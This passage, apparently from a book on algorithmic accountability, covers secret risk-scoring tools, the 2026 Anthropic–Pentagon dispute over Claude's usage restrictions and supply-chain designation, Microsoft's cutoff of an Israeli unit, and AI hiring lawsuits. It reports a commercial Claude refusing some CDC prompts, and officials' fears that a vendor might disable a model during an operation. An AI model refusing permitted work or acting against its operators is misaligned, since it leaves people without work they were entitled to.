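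In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The judge wrote that if secret algorithms prevent a fair process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch, 2017). The district settled and, according to the teachers' union AFT, agreed not to dismiss teachers over algorithmic scores that they can't independently test or challenge.

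This approach puts pressure on the customer without forcing the vendor to reveal its secret. SAS could keep its code secret, but Houston could no longer use the product for the purpose that had made it so powerful. The approach worked partly because teachers could lose their jobs over the scores. In Loomis's case, by contrast, the judge could point to other reasons for the sentence.

### Applicants and targets who never see a score

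Loomis and the teachers at least knew that a score existed. A rejected job applicant may get only a short email, with no sign of whether a person or a program made the decision. Some laws now require employers to disclose that they use these tools, but an applicant who learns that software rejected her still doesn't know which criteria it used.

She can't learn much from her own experience either. In the earlier example of a shortlist that failed the four-fifths rule, 70% of the men and 77.5% of the women got the same rejection. Only someone with the figures for all applicants can see the pattern, and the employer holds those figures. Researchers can send in test résumés, but they have to know which employers use which tool.

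As a result, much of the public evidence about hiring software comes from leaks, as with Amazon, or from companies that agreed to an inspection, as pymetrics did. Vendors with worse products have less reason to agree, so the inspected tools are probably better than average.

Governments can keep secrets without trade secret law. American police can refuse to reveal how some investigative methods work, under a doctrine that *Law Enforcement Privilege* criticises for keeping evidence from defendants. Military classification goes further, because a person on a target list has no hearing at which to request evidence.

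Secrecy also hides these choices from most of the legislators who fund them. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons but normally classifies target lists and detailed rules of engagement. Congress leaves most oversight of classified programmes to a few committees. For the most sensitive programmes, the law allows the Pentagon to brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. Most legislators may therefore vote to fund a targeting system without knowing its cutoffs or how many civilian deaths commanders may accept.

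There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If fighters knew that changing phones raised their scores, they would stop doing it. If they knew that the army wouldn't strike when it expected more than 15 civilian deaths, they could hide among more civilians than that. It's harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing the overall error rate, or the limits that applied in a war that has ended. The public knows such details about Lavender only because officers talked to a journalist.

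### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a hidden formula from its results. Rudin and colleagues tried this with COMPAS, using ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, and extra records from the county's court clerk.

Northpointe's documents describe the violence score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. At any given age, the lowest possible score should therefore go to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has no other risk factors. On a graph of scores against age, these people form the lower edge of the points, which would be a straight line if the documents were right.

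The researchers estimate that an extra year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 at age 20, about eight times the reduction of 0.025 at age 50. These figures apply to the score before the software converts it into a rank out of ten. The estimate is based on just 92 people and on assumptions that only Northpointe could confirm.

The researchers recovered much less of the rest of the formula. A history of violence visibly affected the violence score, but once they had removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the general score. They had no data on the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drugs and alcohol. COMPAS might rely heavily on those answers, or the researchers' data might have been wrong. Some people with serious criminal records had the lowest possible score, and nobody outside the company could tell whether this was due to typing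 errors or the formula working as designed.

ProPublica found that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than white defendants with similar records. But its analysis assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score, which matters because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. After allowing for a curved relationship, Rudin and colleagues found that adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica also found a racial gap in wrongful flags. That finding doesn't depend on the straight-line assumption, though a score based on age alone would produce a similar gap.

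Outsiders also make mistakes that the owner could have prevented or that better records would have exposed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica had processed its data on reoffending within two years. The error shouldn't affect the age curve, which uses only scores and ages. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant accused other researchers of a serious error for writing that COMPAS uses 137 inputs to predict risk, when most of those questions assess a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues used the same figure. The company can correct each critic without publishing the formula.

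### What publishing the weights changes

Disclosure can fix some of this, and it helps most with errors. Anyone can look up the Public Safety Assessment's nine factors and their points. Suppose a clerk had wrongly recorded a missed hearing for the 21-year-old woman accused of threatening a witness. Her lawyer could show that correcting it would lower her score for missed hearings from 4 to 3 and her score for new arrests from 5 to 4, whereas Rodríguez couldn't show how correcting an error would change his COMPAS score.

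A short form is also less likely to contain a mistake. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with nine entries has about a 9% chance of containing an error, and one with 137 entries about a 75% chance. Many of those errors wouldn't affect the risk score. But Rudin and colleagues mention a Californian case in which someone understated a defendant's criminal history on a very simple form. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial.

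Publishing the rules for acting on scores makes it easier to see who is responsible. New Jersey's "no release" rule on gun crimes is public, so anyone can compare it with the scores it overrides. ICE, by contrast, changed its software without announcing the change.

But publishing the points has not given defendants or counties any say over what the Public Safety Assessment predicts. Anyone can see that it predicts arrests, not convictions, but the foundation has kept that target. The points also leave many choices to local officials and judges. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that risk assessments promise objectivity but create "numerous sites of discretion" like these.

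Secrecy therefore can't explain why a county as large as Los Angeles accepts the foundation's target.

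## Contracts, technical access and the power to withdraw a model

Anyone who has the Public Safety Assessment's nine questions can add up the points. The foundation that owns the tool can cancel a county's licence, but the county would still be able to calculate scores. A vendor's control over a language model after the sale depends heavily on whose computers it runs on. A vendor that runs the model itself can cut off a customer within minutes. If the customer runs it, the vendor may only be able to enforce the contract by complaining, suing or refusing to supply the next version.

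### What each side can do after a sale

A vendor's influence starts with training and may continue through filters and the usage policy. The vendor can also replace the model with a newer one or withdraw it.

| Vendor's lever | If the vendor runs the model | If the customer runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Affects every answer | Affects every answer |
| Live filters | Vendor can block requests and tighten the filters at any time | Customer usually decides whether the filters stay on |
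| Usage policy | Vendor can look for violations, if its privacy terms allow | Vendor has to ask, or hear about violations from someone else |
| Replacement | Vendor can change the model overnight | Customer decides when to install a new version |
| Withdrawal | Service stops | Old copy keeps working, but the vendor can refuse to supply new ones |

Buyers also have ways to exert control. They can threaten to switch suppliers, though the threat is weak unless a rival has a comparable model and the right security approvals. They can refuse to sign until the vendor drops a term, or insist on private hosting, which means running the model on computers the vendor can't reach. Governments can sometimes compel vendors by law. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence, but it's unclear whether the president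 could use it to force a company to retrain a model or give up a usage policy.

Private hosting protects a buyer from sudden changes, but a model that learned in training to refuse certain requests will still refuse them.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

The best-documented test of these means of control is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Much of the evidence comes from Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

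American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both prohibitions in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

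That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out, Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger in the first case and as essential to national security in the second.

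Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. But Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

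Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable Claude during a military operation. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could see and change

Lin found that the two remaining restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and it couldn't read the military's prompts or otherwise directly see how the military used Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything.

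Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. A deployed Claude model doesn't learn or change with use. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one. The department and outside cloud companies test the new model before approving it for use, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests.

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, so it isn't the same as an independent inspection. But the government had strong reasons to challenge the evidence and didn't. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

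In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency had run into limits that Anthropic designed for the general public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

With Claude Gov, Anthropic could learn of a breach of its policy only by asking or by reading the news. Asking proved risky when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei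 assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to fear that the company would disable its software.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
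| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin had temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March. In August she ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, that the government had denied it a fair chance to respond, and that officials had punished it for criticising them. She also found that section 3252 doesn't let a secretary forbid contractors to do unrelated business with a company. The department could still buy its AI from another supplier.

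The appeals court took a different view, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The court also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

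Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the ruling depended heavily on how the majority read two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, and the majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training it, and it declines to allow two uses.

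Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using systems "trapped in amber".

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin looked mainly at the copy of Claude that the military already had, which Anthropic couldn't access. The appeals judges also considered the copies the military would need later, which Anthropic would train. A military that wants to keep up with its rivals has to replace its models regularly, so the power to shape or withhold the next one is valuable. But that power works slowly and can't stop an operation already under way, which was the danger Michael had described.

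At the May hearing, the judges had also raised the unpredictability of AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason to test models carefully, but the concern applies to every supplier of large language models.

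The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department tolerated this for years and acted only when contract talks broke down, so the majority concluded that the cause must have been the contract. Lin concluded that it must have been the publicity, because the department had also tolerated Anthropic's usage restrictions for years and acted only when the argument became public.

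Both arguments rule out a possible cause because it had been present for a long time, but several things changed within a few weeks in early 2026. The department made its demand an ultimatum, Anthropic refused it, and the two sides argued about it in the press. In his 27 February post, Hegseth complained about both the refusal and the "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo also supported Lin's view, since it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

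### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Anthropic didn't fit the 2018 law's definition, so she didn't reach the free speech question. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On that reading, the law doesn't cover a company that openly writes a restriction into its contract and then enforces it, because doing so isn't deceptive.

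Bot Mutiny also reports her warning that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The majority's definition seems very broad. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so each "controls" a product in order to "decline to allow" something. Under this reading, a supplier's main protection is that the Secretary must find a significant risk to national security, but courts defer heavily to him on that question.

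On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, one designation is no longer in force, but the other still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

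### A private veto or a right to refuse

The government's best argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

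Michael told Lin's court that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy, and the offer may have been meant as a concession. But an officer with a missile four minutes away can't wait for a software company to answer a call, and no military planner would want to rely on it answering in time.

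Anthropic had different reasons for its two restrictions, and they aren't equally strong. It opposed using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails, so it is well placed to make this judgement. The department could reply that it tests the models too, and that an unreliable defence may be better than none.

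It opposed mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys records on a million people. At ten minutes per person, one analyst would need about 83 working years to read them all, so the cost of labour protects most people's privacy even if the law doesn't. A language model could get through the same records in days. The point is good, but it's an argument for changing the law, which is usually Congress's job. A supplier that restricts surveillance by contract is filling a gap that legislators may have left deliberately.

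If a contract allows "any lawful use" of a model, the Pentagon can widen the permitted uses later without asking the vendor, because much of what restrains American autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite. A specific prohibition in the contract stays until both sides agree to remove it.

Nobody in the case disputes that the department could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. As Lawfare puts it, "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The designations went further. Anthropic told Lin's court that they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million maximum value of its 2025 agreement with the department. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. A company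 with strong principles might give up a $200 million contract, but far fewer would give up ten times as much, so a penalty of this size weakens every supplier's right to refuse, including those that never go to court.

### What the other companies accepted

In the February meeting, Hegseth used his strongest leverage, telling Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the ban. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for its model Grok in classified systems, according to press reports that week.

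OpenAI also accepted use for all lawful purposes, judging by the parts of the agreement it published. But the text refers to existing law and to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI soon added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. The company said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved.

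Anthropic had a firm prohibition in its contract but no technical way to enforce it, whereas OpenAI agreed to a much weaker prohibition but, by its own account, kept control of the filters. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after losing a customer to it, but his criticism is hard to assess from outside. How much the filters matter depends on what they block and whether the department can have them changed.

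The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's terms suggests that it cared more about who had the right to decide than about who had the technical means to interfere with a working model. OpenAI's live filters allowed it to block a request during an operation, which Anthropic couldn't do.

Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. According to press reports in April 2026, its classified agreement with the Pentagon allows any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly says that the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions. That statement of intent may help Google's reputation, but it would be much harder to enforce than a prohibition.

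Kasy's theory implies that when a state and the company that owns a model disagree, the company should usually get its way. In this case neither side did. Anthropic could keep its restrictions because it owned the model, but it lost the customer. The Pentagon threatened a ban and legal compulsion but never got Claude on its own terms. It got other models from competing suppliers on roughly the terms it wanted, which made Anthropic's refusal much less important.

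That could change if one company had a clear lead. In April 2026, weeks after the ban, Amodei discussed Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government seems to have been less willing to do without Anthropic when it wanted something rivals couldn't supply.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

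A vendor that owns the computers its customer relies on can withdraw services, as Microsoft did with some services to an Israeli customer in 2025. In August, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

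Microsoft could cut off the service because the data were in its own data centres, but it was no better than Anthropic at noticing the problem. Smith said the company had respected its customer's privacy and looked only at its own business records, not at the stored calls. A review that Microsoft announced in May had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms. The company looked again only after reporters with sources inside the unit and Microsoft prompted it to.

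Microsoft's withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the Israeli military unit moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. A vendor can withdraw its own service, but a customer with a copy of its data and a second supplier can often carry on.

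Microsoft suffered nothing like Anthropic's designation. Israel is a valuable customer, but it cannot bar Microsoft from the American market. A vendor risks much less by enforcing its policy against a foreign government than against its own.

### Lock-in and who owns what

A buyer's threat to change suppliers works only if the buyer can afford to switch. Lock-in means that leaving a supplier costs so much that the buyer accepts terms it would otherwise reject. Suppose a county pays $100,000 a year for a risk score and a rival offers one for $80,000 a year. Switching would also cost $150,000 for retraining staff, moving records and redrawing the release grid. The county stays with its supplier because switching would cost $550,000 over five years, compared with $500,000 for staying.

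The vendor could use that $50,000 advantage to raise its price or to resist changes to the objective. If the county would prefer a score that predicts convictions instead of arrests, it will switch vendors only if the change is worth more than $50,000 to it. If it stays, an outsider would see a county that had freely renewed its contract.

Lock-in was visible in the Anthropic dispute. The department called Claude an unacceptable risk but gave its offices 180 days to remove it. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and Claude was part of the Maven targeting system. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the changeover, which suggests that the company was hard to replace.

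Security rules also make it harder to switch suppliers. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so a new company can't step in at short notice, however good its model is. The Pentagon was in a stronger position because it had also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, before it needed an alternative.

Swapping one language model for another may be easier than replacing the platform around it. These models all take instructions in plain English, so Palantir could put a different one into Maven without changing the maps, sensor feeds or screens. The instructions would need retesting, because a new model might rank targets differently when an officer asks for the most "strategically important" ones. The platform's owner could therefore have more lasting influence than the model's developer.

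Intellectual-property terms determine what a buyer can keep when it leaves a supplier. Under the Pentagon's standard rules, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use, change and share the software as it likes. If the costs were shared, it normally gets rights for government purposes for five years and unlimited rights after that. For commercial software that a company developed with its own money, the government usually accepts the company's ordinary licence unless it negotiates different terms. Large language models fall mostly into this last category, which helps explain how a company's usage policy ended up in a military contract.

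These rules don't fit AI well, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the department's strategies for acquiring rights in AI systems as "conflicted". For example, if the military improves a commercial model with its own intelligence data, the result contains both the supplier's work and the military's. The military may then have to start again with its next supplier unless the contract gives it the adjusted weights. Copies of its data and instructions would help, but they wouldn't be enough to reproduce the model.

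Since 2025 the White House budget office has told civilian agencies to protect themselves in AI contracts, for instance by making sure they can move their data and stopping vendors from training commercial products on non-public government data without consent. The guidance doesn't cover national security systems.

Courts' own rules may do the most to lock them into a particular tool. New Jersey's twelve-step framework relies on the Public Safety Assessment's six-point scales and violence flag. If the foundation used its right to end the licence, the state would need a new tool and would have to decide again which scores lead to a recommendation of jail. Louisiana can change suppliers more easily because its parole law doesn't name a particular tool.

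A court that replaces COMPAS can keep its old scores but not the secret formula, so it can't score new defendants in the same way or recalculate old scores after a correction. To compare people assessed before and after the switch, the court would need to study how both tools rated the same defendants, and to do so before the COMPAS contract ended.

Employers can find it hard to change vendors once a vendor has trained a model on their staff. An employer that left pymetrics for a rival with different games would have to test its high performers again, even if it had all their performance records. The employer could ask for ownership of the trained model, but the model would be useless without the games. A more valuable contract term might be the right to take the raw game results and the definition of a high performer to another vendor.

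Hiring software usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can change a model for every client at once. HireVue said in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in its video assessments. Many people welcomed that change, but a vendor could make a less welcome one in the same way. If an update comes halfway through a recruitment round, the software will score earlier and later applicants by different standards. An employer can prevent this by requiring the vendor to keep the same version until the round is over.

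## Whom the law holds answerable for the objective

An employer and a vendor can agree in their contract which of them pays if hiring software discriminates, but legislators and judges decide whom a rejected applicant can sue. Whoever ends up paying has much more reason to change the target variable, the cutoff or a constraint than a party that can pass the cost on to someone else.

Suppose a vendor sells one screening model to 300 employers, and the model's target gives each employer a 2% chance of losing a $2 million age-discrimination case. Each employer's expected loss is $40,000, and the total is $12 million. A better target would cost $5 million to develop. No single employer would pay that much, and none of them can change the model. If the vendor is liable for the claims, it can expect to save $7 million by developing the better target.

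A vendor with enough bargaining power can shift the cost of its liability back to the 300 employers through an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover its losses. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, lawyers advise employers to review their indemnities and their rights to audit the software. Liability can also make an age gap harder to prove, because an employer that fears age claims may stop recording applicants' ages.

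### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of human-resources systems, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers that use its software. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and he says they all rejected him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

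A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they sound. If each application has a 3% chance of success, about 5% of people who send a hundred will be rejected every time, even without discrimination. The late-night email suggests that a program sent the rejection, but the program may have applied a requirement that the employer wrote, such as a particular licence. The judge didn't have to settle this, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and considers only whether they add up to a plausible legal claim.

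### When a vendor counts as an employer

Workday argues that it sells software and its customers make the decisions. American discrimination statutes apply to employers, but they count an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency.

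At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If vendors were exempt as well, nobody would be liable. Lin also relied on an older case in which an appeals court held a company that ran a pension scheme liable as the employer's agent for using life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments than women.

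Lin also limited who counts as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because it took no part in choosing whom to reject. Mobley's claim survived because he alleged that Workday's tools did more than apply the employers' own criteria.

Under this ruling, legal responsibility roughly follows control of the objective. An employer that writes the rule itself is solely responsible for it. The tutoring company iTutorGroup was in that position in 2023, when it paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A vendor that decides what counts as a good match may also be responsible.

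The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, argued that it only produced scores and that banks decided who got a loan. The Court of Justice held that if a bank draws strongly on a score, producing that score is itself an automated decision, which EU privacy law restricts. The judges worried about the same kind of gap as Lin did. A rejected borrower might get no explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, or from SCHUFA, which said it had decided nothing.

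Language models are harder to classify. If a recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants for "fit", the employer writes the criterion and the model interprets it. The chatbot's developer looks more like the spreadsheet company because it didn't build a hiring tool, but a spreadsheet doesn't interpret "fit". A vendor that packages the same model as a résumé screener looks much more like Workday.

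### What the judge has decided, and what she hasn't

| Date | Ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | A vendor can be an employer's agent |
| May 2025 | Rejected applicants aged 40 or over can receive notice of the age claim and join it as a group |
| March 2026 | Applicants, and not only existing employees, can sue over the unequal effects of a practice on older people |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law and a disability claim can go ahead |
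| July 2026 | Workday can't appeal the March ruling yet |

In the May 2025 order, Lin treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy applying to everyone in the group, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). When Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", the trade publication HR Dive reported.

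The June 2026 ruling could affect vendors most. Lin held that California's discrimination law, which usually protects people in California, can also cover applicants and jobs elsewhere because Workday designs and runs its tools in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday would be liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers were liable too. Lin threw out one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the same tools to hire its own staff, both of which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

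None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes a motion to dismiss as a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools look only at job qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

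On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people bringing age claims, and to stop the plaintiffs from representing potentially millions of other applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The lawsuit challenges three features built by two companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and its customers handed over did not include it.

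Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison shows little without a count of how often each group of employers said yes. If 95% of applications fail without the software and 97% fail with it, nearly all applicants in both groups will report the same outcomes, even though the software cuts the chance of success by 40%, from 5% to 3%.

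Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and much depends on who controls the settings. If each employer decides what the features reward, Workday is less likely to count as the employers' agent. The applicants would also have less in common, so each might have to sue separately, which few people would do over a job they might not have got anyway. Splitting control among hundreds of customers could therefore protect the vendor without making any customer much more likely to be sued.

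### A match score as a credit report

In January 2026 two other applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold's software scores applicants for large employers. The complaint accuses the company of making "hidden credit reports", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold collected personal data on more than a billion workers and used it to score them. The software also allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

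The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer must get a person's permission before obtaining a report and show them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The person can then dispute mistakes. People who sue under the Act don't have to prove discrimination, and the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations. If a wilful violation affected a million applicants, the minimum would be $100 million.

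Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reported. That argument is weaker if Eightfold adds data from elsewhere to what applicants send in, as the plaintiffs allege.

A win for the plaintiffs would do little to change the objective. An applicant could correct a wrong job title but couldn't dispute the decision to favor people who resemble current staff. Eightfold could probably avoid the Act by no longer using outside data, and keep the same objective.

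### The federal retreat

The strongest American limit on a hiring objective is disparate-impact law, which lets people challenge a practice for its unequal effects, whatever the employer intended. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces this law, puts its central test as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Her *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) argues that this question works for software as well as for older hiring tests. When applied to software, it is essentially a test of the target variable, the outcome the software is built to predict.

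The EEOC supported Mobley's case at first. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, and in September the EEOC told its offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by the end of the month. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency also cut many of the statisticians and economists who would have built such cases.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the government should presume that hiring tests are related to the job, and that only "irrational or arbitrary practices" can create liability. A model that predicts managers' ratings would easily pass this standard, even if the managers were biased, because wanting well-rated employees is rational.

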